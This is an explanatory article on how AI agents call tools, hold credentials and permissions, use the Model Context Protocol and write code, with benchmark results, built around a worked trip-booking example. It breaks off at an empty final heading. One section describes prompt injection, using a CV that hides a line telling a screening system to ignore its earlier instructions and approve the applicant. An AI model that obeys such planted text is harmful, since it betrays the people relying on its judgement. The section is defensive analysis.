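# AI agents that use tools, write code and act through accounts, and the access this requires

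## What an agent, a tool and access are

An AI agent is a language model together with software that carries out what the model writes. Agents search the web, edit files, run programs, fill in forms, send messages and, in some products, spend money. The model itself only takes in text, and often images, and produces more text. Nothing further happens until another program reads that text and acts on it. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, says that the model "never runs anything on its own." A model can therefore write "I have booked the 7.40 train" even if no program has made the booking.

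### The loop

The software around the model is the harness. At its core is a loop of four steps:

1. Request: the harness sends the model the user's task and a list of tools, which are operations outside the model that the harness is ready to run. The model's output is either an answer in prose or a tool call, a structured piece of text that names one tool and gives its arguments.
2. Execution: the harness picks the call out of the output and runs the operation, for instance a search or a change to a file.
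3. Result: the harness turns whatever came back, including any error message, into text and adds it to the conversation.
4. Next request: the harness sends the model the whole conversation, now longer by one call and one result, and the model produces another call or a final answer.

The loop normally ends when an output contains no tool call. It can also end early if the output reaches a length limit or the model refuses to continue. *Tool Use and Function Calling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on training language models, shows the loop in about ten lines of code.

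A worked example in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* shows how much the model depends on this exchange. The programmer offers a tool that looks up the weather and passes on a question about San Francisco. The model first outputs a call to that tool, with the city as the argument. The programmer's code returns "15 degrees Celsius, partly cloudy", which is a placeholder the programmer typed in, not a reading from a weather service. The model then writes a sentence telling the user that this is the current weather. The model receives only a description of each tool and the result of each call, not the code in between, so its input doesn't show whether a reading is live or made up.

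### Model, harness and agent

Engineers now write the relation as agent = model + harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) credits the formula's popularity to a series of early 2026 posts from LangChain, which makes software libraries for building agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinction using an older term, "scaffolding". Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) says an agent system consists of at least one generative model and "scaffolding software that equips the model with tools". Some authors reserve "scaffold" for what programmers assemble before the agent starts and "harness" for what runs afterwards. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) drops that distinction on the grounds that harnesses keep rebuilding the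 scaffold's contents while the agent works.

*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) gives the strictest account of how much harness an agent needs. It sets four conditions and considers what is left when each is removed. Without a loop, the system answers once and stops. Without tools, the model can neither observe nor change anything outside its own text. Without some management of context (the text a model can take in at one time), results pile up until they crowd out what matters. Without controls that do not depend on the model following instructions, such as spending limits or automatic checks, nobody can tell whether the agent did what its final message claims. This last condition seems to belong to a definition of a *good* harness, because a loop with no limits still acts on the world.

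In practice, harnesses don't always meet this definition strictly. Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven harnesses for programming work. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has roughly 100 lines of code, consisting of a loop, a cap on cost and steps, and a single tool, the command line. It never trims its history, so on a strict reading of de Macedo's condition about context it would not count as a harness. Yet its developers report scores on a standard test of software repair in the same range as those of systems about a thousand times its size. The developers measured those scores themselves, with different models and on different dates, so the comparison supports only the claim that a very small harness can be enough. At the other end, Anthropic's Claude Code has 43 tools. The number of tools is a poor guide to what an agent can do, because a single command line can replace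 many narrower tools.

An agent can divide the user's request into sub-tasks. A sub-task is a part of the request that the agent handles as a separate step, using a tool, a short program that the model writes, or another agent. NIST's definition allows for systems of several sub-agents, with software that coordinates them.

### Tools, credentials, permissions and access

Suppose an employee asks an agent to arrange a two-day business trip for at most 600 euros. The agent has to find two free days in a calendar and search for fares. It has to book a room through a hotel site that offers no programming interface, only pages for people to click through. It also needs an email account for confirmations and questions, and a means of payment.

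Everything on that list lies outside the model, so it requires a tool. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool invocation as any request from a model that makes an outside system "read, write, compute, transmit, transform, retrieve, or act on information". This deliberately broad definition covers both looking at a calendar and paying for a ticket, because both need somebody's authority even though their consequences differ. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which reports on a workshop of about 140 experts, sorts tools by whether they help a model perceive (internet search, a company database), reason (a calculator, a memory file) or act. Tools for acting include logins, wallets, calendars, running code, operating a computer and making phone calls.

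Most of these tools send requests to a service that has to identify whom each request is made for. A credential is the secret used to prove this: a password, a key, or a token (a string of characters that a service issues and later accepts as proof). The harness or the machine it runs on can hold the credential, so the model need not see it. A permission is one operation on one resource that a system allows the holder of a given credential to perform, such as reading a particular calendar or sending from a particular mailbox. An agent's access is all the permissions it has through its tools, its credentials and the machine that runs its code. Its reach is what it could bring about indirectly, through other programs and people, and can be much larger than its access.

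Access matters more because of a weakness in the loop. Results return to the model as text in the same stream as the user's instructions, and strangers write some of that text. Prompt injection is text in a page, file or message that the agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. An applicant hides a line in the CV telling the system to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may comply.

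Databases can prevent older attacks of this kind by keeping commands and data apart, so that nothing a visitor types into a form runs as a command. A language model has no such boundary, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C accepts that training and marking can make attacks less likely to succeed, but doubts that anyone will eliminate the problem. He advises designers to assume that an attacker may be able to use any tool the model can call. The possible damage then depends on the agent's access, which is one argument for least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task needs, and only while it needs them.

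### Ability, tools and permissions

People often say that an agent "can" or "cannot" do something without distinguishing between what the model is able to do, which tools the harness provides, and what those tools are permitted to access. An action is possible only if all three allow it.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave OpenAI's model GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model had access to the web but lacked the ability to use it. A model trained only on ordinary text would not have been able to write commands in the browser's format, and the browser ignored any other output. The team therefore collected around 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser, mostly to answer everyday questions, and trained the model on them.

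Lambert gives the example of a user who asks a model to move all the research papers in a downloads folder to another folder and put each paper's date in its file name. A current model could easily write the right commands. But without a tool that can change files, it can't move or rename the papers, however good the model is.

Suppose the model in the trip example fills in the details of a new calendar entry correctly, and the harness offers a tool for creating entries. The calendar service will still reject the request if the credential gives permission only to read. Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether that party may do this particular thing. The agent in this example passes authentication but fails authorization, so using a more capable model would not change the result.

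One early experiment gives a rough count of how often an agent's failures came from the model's ability and how often from its tools. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a model answer questions through a deliberately weak interface to Wikipedia, which could fetch the first five sentences of an article, find the next sentence containing a given phrase, and submit an answer. They then examined a sample of 50 failures. In 47% the model had reasoned badly, often by repeating the same step. In 23% the search had returned nothing useful. Most of the rest were answers that the researchers judged correct but that did not match the official wording. Permissions could hardly have caused any failures, since the interface only read public pages.

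The distinction matters because different people control each part and can change it without changing the others. When a developer releases a better model, every agent built on it becomes more capable with the same tools and credentials. When an administrator widens a token's permissions, an agent gains access without any change to its model. Ability can also make up for a missing tool, as when mini-SWE-agent edits files through the command line because it has no editor, but it can't make up for a missing permission in the same way if the service enforces its limits properly. NIST's workshop report separates tools from permissions for a similar reason. It classifies agents by whether they can only read, can write within limits, or can write freely, and by whether they work among trusted or untrusted material. An agent that compiles a report from the open web is read-only, and one that operates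 a whole computer can write freely, though both may run on the same model.

### A short history

Lambert traces the idea of a neural network that operates other programs to around 2015 and a system named Neural Programmer-Interpreters, which learned to represent and execute programs. In December 2021, WebGPT applied the idea to a general language model, which used typed commands to search, follow links, scroll and quote. When human judges compared the best version's answers with those of the people who had demonstrated the task for it, they preferred the model's 56% of the time. In October 2022, ReAct did without most of the special training. It gave an existing model between one and six worked examples that alternated written reasoning with actions and their results, and the model continued the pattern. In a text game about household chores, it beat systems trained on thousands of examples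 by 34 percentage points. Most of today's agents use a method derived from this alternation of reasoning and action.

In *Toolformer*, published in February 2023, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues used a handful of demonstrations per tool to train a model to decide when to call a calculator, a search engine or a calendar, and with what arguments. OpenAI began selling the technique that June as function calling, which let programmers describe a tool and receive structured calls to it. In October 2024 Anthropic released computer use, in which a model reads screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. A month later it released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for offering tools to any compatible agent. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share built to take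 actions rather than only look things up.

### What agents do in late 2026

Programming is the most developed use. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral each have a coding agent that reads, edits, runs and tests code, and several open-source projects compete with them. Lambert also lists current uses such as assistants inside Microsoft Office and Google Workspace, agents that query databases, and tools for scientific and medical work. Hale (2026), in *'The EU's next chapter in AI is agentic'*, reports OpenAI's claim that agent use is rising across Europe but still trails other markets. OpenAI sells agents, so the claim deserves some caution.

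Agents are less established for private errands. According to National Law Review's *AI Agents Need More Than Curiosity*, consumer agents already compare products and book travel, but adoption appears to be concentrated among well-paid, highly educated office workers. The article cites a Pew Research Center finding that 51% of Americans had avoided AI chatbots, with privacy among the main reasons. Chatbots need far less access than agents. Other surveys it mentions suggest people hesitate to let an agent read their email, rebook their travel, move money or shop on its own. The 600-euro trip would require most of these permissions.

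## How a model calls a tool

Before the agent books anything for the two-day trip, it has to check when the employee is free, which takes one tool call to the calendar.

### One call from start to finish

Suppose the harness offers a tool that finds free days. The programmer who wrote the tool also wrote a definition of it, and the harness sends the model this definition together with the employee's request:

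```json
{
  "name": "find_free_days",
  "description": "List runs of consecutive working days with no appointments in the user's calendar.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "from": {"type": "string", "description": "First date to search, YYYY-MM-DD"},
      "to": {"type": "string", "description": "Last date to search, YYYY-MM-DD"},
      "days": {"type": "integer", "description": "Number of consecutive days needed"}
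    },
    "required": ["from", "to", "days"]
  }
}
```

The notation is JSON, a plain-text format that pairs labels with values. The description explains in ordinary words what the tool does. The schema lists the arguments, their types, and which ones a call must include.

By default, the model's output determines whether a tool call happens. According to Anthropic, Claude calls a tool when the request matches the tool's description and the answer isn't already in the conversation. Programmers can make a call more or less likely with a sentence in their instructions, or force one with a setting.

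If the employee asked for "some time in November", the model might produce this:

```json
{
  "name": "find_free_days",
  "arguments": {"from": "2026-11-01", "to": "2026-11-30", "days": 2}
}
```

The model generates the call as it generates any other text, usually placing it between special markers. Software finds the markers, extracts the call and attaches an identifier, which the harness uses to match the result to the call.

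Either the harness or the program behind the tool then validates the call by checking that the named tool exists and that the arguments fit the schema. A call that gives the word "two" where the schema requires an integer should fail here, before anything reaches the calendar.

Where the call then runs depends on the tool. Anthropic distinguishes client tools, which run in the programmer's application, from server tools, which run on Anthropic's machines. The calendar lookup would be a client tool, and the harness would send the request to the calendar service with the employee's credential. A web search for fares could be a server tool, in which case the programmer writes no code for the search. Where a tool runs affects what it can access. A client tool can use whatever files and credentials the programmer gives it, whereas Anthropic's code-execution tool runs in an isolated container.

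The harness then returns the result, perhaps "3–4 November; 17–18 November", and the model produces its next output. This could be two fare searches, one for each pair of dates, since a model can request several calls at once.

Failures also come back as results. The *Tools* page (2026) of the specification for Model Context Protocol, an open standard, separates protocol errors from tool execution errors. A call to a tool that doesn't exist produces a protocol error, which a model is unlikely to be able to fix. A tool execution error comes from the operation itself and often contains enough information for the model to try again. In the specification's example, a travel tool rejects a departure date in the past, and the error message includes today's date. The specification recommends passing such messages to the model so that it can correct the call.

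### Valid form and correct arguments

Harnesses can prevent malformed calls altogether with constrained decoding. A model writes one token at a time. (Tokens in this sense are words and fragments of words, and have nothing to do with the tokens that services issue as credentials.) At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one. Constrained decoding adds a filter before the pick. The software works out from the schema which tokens could still lead to a valid call, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. If A is the set of allowed tokens and p(t) is the model's original probability for token t, each allowed token receives

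p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(s), summed over all tokens s in A.

Suppose the model has written `"days":` and assigns a probability of 60% to a token that begins the word "two", 30% to the digit 2 and 2% to the digit 3. The remaining 8% goes to other tokens that can't begin an integer. The filter leaves only the two digits, so the probability of 2 rises to about 94% and that of 3 to about 6%. A call written this way fits the schema unless a length limit cuts it off.

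But the filter contains no information about the calendar or the employee, so it accepts a search that starts on 1 November 2025 even though that date is a year out of date. Required arguments can make this worse, because the filter prevents the model from omitting them once it has begun a call. In Anthropic's example, a user asks "What's the weather?" without naming a place, and the model may fill in New York. Anthropic says that its Opus models are much more likely to notice the missing information and ask for it, while its Sonnet models may infer a plausible value.

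Schemas also leave some conventions unspecified. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) describes a tool for creating support tickets whose due date can be any string. "2024-11-06" and "Nov 6, 2024" both fit the schema, though the ticket system may accept only one of them. A stricter schema could specify the date format, but not when to include the reporter's phone number. Anthropic addresses this by including a few example calls in the tool's definition. In the company's internal tests, these examples raised accuracy on complex arguments from 72% to 90%.

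### How models learn to call tools

WebGPT used thousands of paid human demonstrations. Lambert explains that such recordings are expensive, so most training examples now come from models, which either generate them in bulk or, as in Toolformer, label their own. An example looks much like any other training conversation but opens with a list of the available tools.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce recorded runs. Training adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. A recorded run also contains text that the model didn't write, such as the calendar's reply, and developers typically exclude that text from the loss:

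L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and mₜ is 1 if the model is supposed to write that token and 0 if it came from a tool or the user. The model still reads the calendar's reply, which can influence what it writes next, but it isn't trained to predict the reply. Otherwise, training would also reward the model for guessing what a calendar is about to return, which is close to training it to make up results.

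Fine-tuning on examples teaches a model the format of a tool call and the basic choice of tool. Developers can then train it on pairs of better and worse runs, which Lambert says can improve its decisions about when to call a tool and when to answer directly.

For tasks with many steps, the natural method is reinforcement learning. The model attempts the whole task, alternating calls and results, and a grader assigns a single reward at the end. Training then makes the choices in successful runs more likely, and as before, it applies only to the tokens that the model wrote. For the trip, the reward might be 1 if the agent has booked travel and a room on two free days for at most 600 euros, and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to write down the correct sequence of calls, but a single number has to cover perhaps twenty decisions. An agent that read the employee's entire mailbox along the way would get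 the same reward as one that didn't, unless the grader also checked for that.

Lambert credits OpenAI's o3 with a substantial step forward in combining reasoning with many tool calls. Developers also train models on particular tools. For example, Anthropic publishes fixed schemas for a command line, a text editor and a few other tools, and trains Claude on those exact schemas. With a tool the model wasn't trained on, such as a company's own calendar tool, it has to rely on the tool's definition and its general skill at calling tools.

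### The Model Context Protocol

In the example so far, the agent's programmer also wrote the calendar tool. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the calendar's maker can write the tool once for every compatible application. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the AI application, such as Claude Code or Claude Desktop. It keeps the conversation, enforces security rules and controls the connections. A server is a program that offers tools, either on the user's machine or over the internet. A client is the part of the host that communicates with one server, so an agent that uses separate servers for a calendar, a mailbox and a travel service has three clients.

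Under this design, a server shouldn't be able to read the whole conversation or see inside other servers. The calendar server receives two dates and a number of days, but not the purpose of the trip unless the model includes it in an argument.

Tool use relies mainly on two requests. The client uses `tools/list` to ask a server for its tool definitions, which the host then passes to the model. It uses `tools/call` to send a tool's name and arguments and receive the result. A server can tailor the list to the credential that comes with the request. If the employee has granted only permission to read the calendar, the server can leave out the tool for creating entries. Whoever wrote the server also wrote the definitions, so they deserve some suspicion. The Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to distrust a server's annotations, which describe how a tool behaves, unless they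 trust the server.

As of September 2026, the latest version of the Model Context Protocol specification was the one dated 28 July 2026 (Granados, 2026). Its main change is that the protocol no longer has sessions. Previously, a client had to open a session and attach the session's identifier to every request, which tied the client to the copy of the server that had issued the identifier. Now a client can run a search with a single request that any copy can answer (Model Context Protocol release candidate, 2026). This makes it easier to spread heavy traffic over many machines.

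Some tasks still need a server to remember something between calls, such as a half-finished booking. The server then returns a handle, a short string that the model must include in later calls. The Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement argues that this works better than hidden session data because the model can see the handle and pass it from one tool to another. However, anyone who obtains the handle could try to use it, so where users log in, the specification recommends that the server check on every call whether the caller is entitled to that booking.

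A server can also respond to a call by requesting more information. The client asks the user for it, then sends the call again with the answer attached. A travel server could use this to have the employee confirm a price before it books.

The specification says there "should" always be a person who can refuse a call. In technical standards, "should" makes this a recommendation, while "must" would make it a requirement, so a host that never asks the user anything still complies. Servers are required to check all inputs and control access.

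### Too many tools

Connecting a server is so easy that agents can end up with more tools than they can handle well. Anthropic measured the tool definitions from five servers, including those for the code-hosting site GitHub and the workplace chat service Slack. The definitions of their 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens before the user had typed anything. Slack's 11 tools accounted for about 21,000 of these tokens, almost as many as GitHub's 35 tools. In one case at Anthropic, the definitions took up 134,000 tokens.

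Anthropic reports that the most common failures when models call tools are choosing the wrong tool and giving wrong arguments, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. Two servers may also offer tools with the same name. The MCP specification recommends that hosts tell them apart, for example by putting the server's name before the tool's name.

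Anthropic's solution is to let the model search for tools. The harness leaves most tool definitions out of the model's input and provides a search tool, which takes up about 500 tokens. If the model searches for "github", for example, it receives only the matching definitions. In Anthropic's illustration with more than 50 tools, this reduced the model's input from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. In the company's own tests with large tool collections, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5.

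These figures come from the company that sells the feature and date from November 2025. The newer model gained much less in accuracy than the older one, so current models may gain even less, though they would still save the space. The search also adds a step to each task. Anthropic sees little benefit for agents with fewer than ten tools.

Searching for tools reduces how much the model reads, but the model can still find and call every tool. An administrator who wants to narrow the agent's access has to remove tools or permissions.

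### Agents as tools

The program behind a tool can itself be an agent. The trip agent might have a tool named `find_hotel` with one argument, a written description of what the employee needs. When the model calls it, the harness starts a second loop with its own model, instructions and tools. This second agent searches for hotels, compares them and writes an answer, which the harness returns to the first model. The first model makes the call and receives the result in the same way as for a calendar lookup.

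The two agents can use different models. Anthropic offers an "advisor" tool that lets a faster model consult a more capable one partway through its work. The faster model handles the routine steps, and the user pays for the more capable one only when the faster model calls it.

The other main benefit is saving space in the conversation. The harness sends the model the whole conversation at every step, so the model processes a long result each time. Suppose the hotel search brings in 40,000 tokens of web pages, and the trip agent needs ten more steps afterwards. If the pages stay in its conversation, the model processes 400,000 extra tokens. If a second agent reads the pages and returns a 300-token summary, the figure falls to 3,000. Storing processed text for reuse reduces the repeated computation, but the pages still take attention away from everything else the model has to consider.

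The second agent needs its own instructions and tool definitions and makes its own series of requests, so delegating a short job can take more work than it saves. Information also gets lost in both directions. The hotel agent has no information about the employee's early meeting unless the first model passes it on, and the first model receives only what the summary includes. The second agent may also have permissions that the first lacks, in which case the first can use delegation to get things done that it couldn't do itself.

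### Benchmark scores and typical errors

The tasks in *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark from the AI data and evaluation company Scale, are close in size to the trip. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks on 36 real MCP servers with 220 tools. A task takes three to six calls, usually to more than one server, and in a third of the tasks later steps depend on earlier results. The model sees 10 to 25 tools, including several that look plausible but don't help.

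The best model in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.5, passed 62.3% of the tasks. In April 2026, Scale changed the grading model, allowed for temporary tool failures and replaced a limit of 20 turns with a budget of 100 calls. Opus 4.5 now scores 69.8%, so the rule changes explain part, but not most, of the rise in published scores. Under the same revised rules, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scores 88.1%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 85.8%. Each figure has a margin of about two points, so the order of these three is uncertain.

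An answer can also pass without being fully correct. Another model compares the final answer with a list of correct claims and passes it if it matches at least 75% of them. An answer with the right train, hotel and price but the wrong date would pass.

The Toolathlon benchmark, introduced in *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), is stricter. It has 108 tasks in 32 applications, and a script checks what the agent has changed. In one task, the agent collects homework from an inbox, runs each student's program and enters the marks in a course system, using only the latest submission from anyone who sent several. Tasks take about 20 turns on average, and the requests are often vague, as real ones are. In October 2025 the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded in 38.6% of attempts. That score is now a year old. The model was also inconsistent, which matters because an agent doing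 real work usually gets one attempt. With three attempts at each task, it succeeded at least once on 51.9% of the tasks and all three times on only 20.4%.

τ-bench tests customer-service agents in conversation. Sierra, a company that builds such agents, has since extended it with a banking version, in which the model has to search 698 documents, reason about what it finds and carry out several calls while a customer is waiting.

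Scale has also sorted the failures on MCP-Atlas. These are the four most common patterns, averaged over all the models it tested:

| What went wrong | Share of failures | What it would look like in the trip |
|---|---|---|
| The model called no tools | 36.0% | It replies that it can't see the calendar |
| It completed only part of the task | 25.8% | It finds a train and forgets the hotel |
| It gave wrong or missing arguments | 14.2% | It searches for fares in the wrong month |
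| It drew a wrong conclusion from correct results | 8.5% | It gets the right fares but adds them up wrongly |

The accompanying text still names Opus 4.5 as the leader, so the shares probably describe weaker models than today's best, but they show that malformed calls were only part of the problem. In one published example, a user wanted a summary of a research paper and figures from the company's advertising database. GLM 4.5 found the paper, looked for the figures in data about construction companies, and reported that it couldn't find any. GPT-5 found the right database and pointed out that three campaigns had tied for first place.

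Li and colleagues found no significant link across models between how often tools returned errors and how many tasks a model solved, perhaps because an error message helps the model understand the tool. But for most individual models, runs with errors succeeded less often than runs without them. Calls to tools that don't exist seemed more harmful, and the leading models rarely made them.

Very long results, such as the full source of a web page or every row of a database, also made most models less likely to succeed. Between 15% and 35% of runs, depending on the model, included at least one such result. Many of the tasks in these runs were logically simple, such as comparing prices. If a model can write a short program to pick out the prices, it doesn't have to read the rest of the result.

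## Writing and running code for a sub-task

The calendar lookup left the trip agent with two possible pairs of dates, 3–4 and 17–18 November, and it now has to compare fares. Suppose the employee could leave from any of four stations and five operators serve the route, so covering every combination takes 40 searches. If each search returns 1,500 tokens of times, prices and conditions, ordinary tool calls put 60,000 tokens before the model, which needs only a handful of the fares. The agent can write a program instead:

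```python
from itertools import product
from tools import search_fares

dates = [("2026-11-03", "2026-11-04"), ("2026-11-17", "2026-11-18")]
stations = ["Central", "North", "South", "Airport"]
operators = ["A", "B", "C", "D", "E"]

valid = []
for (out, back), station, operator in product(dates, stations, operators):
    for fare in search_fares(out, back, station, operator):
        if fare["arrives"] <= "10:00" and fare["price"] <= 400:
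            valid.append(fare)

valid.sort(key=lambda fare: fare["price"])
print(valid[:3])
```

The program runs all 40 searches, keeps the trips that arrive by 10:00 and are cheap enough to leave at least 200 euros for a room, and prints the three cheapest. The model reads those three, perhaps 150 tokens, and the other results never enter the conversation.

The saving is larger if the agent would otherwise have searched one fare at a time. The harness resends the whole conversation at every step, so the model would process the first result 40 times, the next one 39 times, and so on:

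1,500 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 1,230,000 tokens

### Writing, running and repairing

To run code, the model makes an ordinary tool call whose argument is the text of a program. The harness passes the text to the execution environment, which is the machine or isolated container where the agent's code runs. When the program stops, the harness sends the model any printed output and error message. If the program failed, the model writes a corrected version, and the cycle repeats until the program works or the harness reaches its limit on attempts.

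Suppose the fare tool returns prices as text, such as "189.00 EUR". Python can't compare text with the number 400, so the program stops and prints an error that identifies the line and the two types. The error usually gives the model enough information to add a step that removes the currency and converts the rest to a number.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to order an iPad Pro through a company's service catalogue by sending requests from a command line. Some requests failed because of misplaced quotation marks, and others because they went to addresses that didn't exist. The agent fixed the quoting problem by writing the request to a temporary file, tried other addresses and completed the order.

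Failures like these are fairly common. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, gave agents a shell, a program that runs typed commands, and had them work in a simulated software company. About 8% of the shell calls failed. After 76% of those failures, the agent's next call began with the same command, so it was probably retrying with a correction. The figure doesn't measure how many of the corrections worked.

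The cycle only catches errors that produce a message or an obviously odd result. The fare program has an error that does neither. It compares times as text, character by character, and since 9 is greater than 1, it puts "9:45" after "10:00". If an operator writes its times without a leading zero, the program drops every train that arrives before ten and prints three fares that look reasonable.

### Code that computes an answer

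Some programs call no tools. Once the agent has a fare of 189 euros, a room at 193 euros for one night and 14.80 euros in local transport, it can use Python to calculate the total, 396.80 euros. A model that writes the total directly is predicting its digits instead of calculating them. Scale found wrong sums from correct figures among the failures on MCP-Atlas. Code doesn't prevent errors caused by the model leaving an item out.

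The same approach works for spreadsheets and long documents. Mak and colleagues also tested agents on tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. In those tasks, the typical shell call contained 12 lines of code, and about two thirds of calls included a loop or a condition. In the simulated software company, where agents mostly strung short commands together, the typical call had two lines.

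### Code that calls other tools

The fare program is in a different group because it calls a tool 40 times. Anthropic supports such programs through a feature called programmatic tool calling. The programmer marks which tools code may call, and Anthropic's software turns each of their definitions into a Python function. The model writes a program that uses these functions. When the program calls one of them, it pauses until the programmer's application runs the tool and returns the result. The application uses the same checks and credentials as it does when the model calls a tool directly. The model receives only the program's final output.

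In an example from Anthropic, a manager asks which members of a 20-person team exceeded their travel budget for the quarter, and each person has between 50 and 100 expense items. If the model calls the tools directly, more than 2,000 items enter the conversation and the model has to add them up by reading. If it writes a program to do this, it receives only the two or three names. Anthropic, which sells this feature, reports from its own tests that average token use fell from 43,588 to 27,297 across a set of complex research tasks. Accuracy improved much less, from 25.6% to 28.5% on one internal test.

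Writing a program is wasted effort for a single lookup with a short answer, and a poor choice when the model needs to read the results itself. Code can filter hotels by price, but the model has to read the reviews to judge whether a room is quiet enough to work in.

Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, found the same division on 34 tasks with ten MCP servers. Direct calls often took dozens of turns, while code usually took one, used fewer tokens and finished sooner on average. Quality was similar in most settings. But on some tasks with three servers, code did worse because the program lacked a branch for a situation that an agent working step by step could notice and handle. Step-by-step calls also worked better for open-ended work, such as judging relevance or summarising discussions. The models were GPT-4o and two versions of GPT-4.1,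 all old by now, and GPT-4o graded the answers.

### Code compared with JSON calls

The idea that models should act through code dates back at least to CodeAct (2024), which reported up to 20% higher task success with 30% fewer turns. The method is popular, but it is less clear whether current models gain as much from it.

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared having a model write tool calls as JSON with having it write a Python program that makes them. It tested 14 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 309 items from a standard test of tool calling. Each item has a request, some available functions and a list of correct calls. Code matched or beat JSON for 11 of the 14 models, with gains of up to 10.6 percentage points.

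But one of the 11 is a tie, and only the two largest gains, both of 10.6 points, clearly exceed the margins of error. Those gains belong to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, which did surprisingly badly with JSON. Sol scored 72.2% in that format, while GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 81.9%. Writing code raised Sol's score to 82.8%, about the same as GPT-4o's with JSON. The average across all 14 models was slightly lower with code (77.0%) than with JSON (78.6%).

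Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, account for much of that deficit. They wrote the characters `\n` where their programs needed an actual line break, so any program longer than one line failed. This error also explains part of the weakest result for code, an average loss of 14.1 points in the parallel categories, where a request requires several independent calls.

In a separate test of parallel calls, however, code matched or beat JSON for 13 models. The test had 32 items, each requiring between 7 and 48 calls. Claude Sonnet 5 could list up to 70 JSON calls reliably but began to omit some at 72, and at 100 it never produced the full list. With code it made all 100. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 100 in either format, so the limit isn't inherent to JSON. Code began to use fewer tokens than JSON at about 26 calls, because a loop takes the same few lines however often it runs. The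 40 fare searches would be past that point.

Patel and colleagues also tested chains, in which one call needs the result of an earlier one. Sonnet 5 rose from 80.8% with JSON to 96.2% with code. This is weak evidence that programs help with chains, where they ought to help most, because the test's functions are stand-ins that return their own arguments instead of a result. In one task, the model has to find the circumference of a circle with radius 7 and use it as the side of a square. The circumference function returns only the radius, so the model's program calculates 2π × 7 from a formula the model remembers and passes 43.98 to the next function. An agent can't get a train fare from memory in this way. If the hotel budget is whatever is left after the fare, the program has to take the fare from the search result, and the test doesn't check whether a model can write that correctly.

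Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, did use tools that return data, 42 of them on 12 simulated servers. In one version of the experiment, the function descriptions given to the model included the shape of each result: whether it was a list or a single record, which fields it had and of what types. In the other, the model learned only that a function returned a record or a list. These are the shares of 119 tasks that three open-weight models completed:

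| Model | Direct calls | Code, with return shapes | Code, without return shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

Without the shapes, Gemma lost 22.7 points and Nemotron 39.5, which put both well below their scores with direct calls. This is probably because a model sees the result of a direct call before it has to use it, but when writing a program it has to write `fare["price"]` before it has seen a fare. If the field is actually named `amount`, the program fails. Rai's agents could run at most three programs per task, so they had little room to find the right field names by trial and error.

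With the return shapes included, code used 70% to 90% fewer tokens than direct calls, though Gemma's small gain in success was within the margin of error. Rai, an independent researcher, wrote the tasks from 21 templates and the return shapes by hand, so the exact figures may not carry over to real servers. The effect is still large enough to cast doubt on other comparisons, because a study that doesn't control for the information a model is given about return values may partly measure the quality of the documentation.

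In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) asked the narrower question of whether specialised tools add anything for an agent that can already run code. They ran two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with three sets of tools: the full set, a command line with tools for reading files, and a single tool for running code. All three sets let the agents run programs, so the study did not compare code with JSON.

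For success they added almost nothing. Pass rates with the single tool stayed within three points of the alternatives. Cost varied more, and it depended on both the agent and the work:

| Agent | Self-contained computing tasks | Repairs to existing software |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24.6% cheaper | 14.4% dearer (not significant) |
| Codex | 6.7% cheaper (not significant) | 19.9% cheaper |

Each figure compares the single code tool with the cheaper of the other two sets. Codex saved money on repairs partly because its programs printed less. In one run, a broad keyword search with the standard tools matched unrelated data and returned about 40,000 characters, while the code version returned about 1,500. Without its dedicated editing tool, Claude Code had to write a program for every file change, which raised its output by 40%. Most of its extra cost came from tasks it failed anyway. On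 tasks it solved with every tool set, the cost difference was 4.1%.

For the trip, these points favour writing a program for the 40 fare searches, provided the fare tool's output is documented. They give no reason to write one for the calendar lookup.

### Code kept as a new tool

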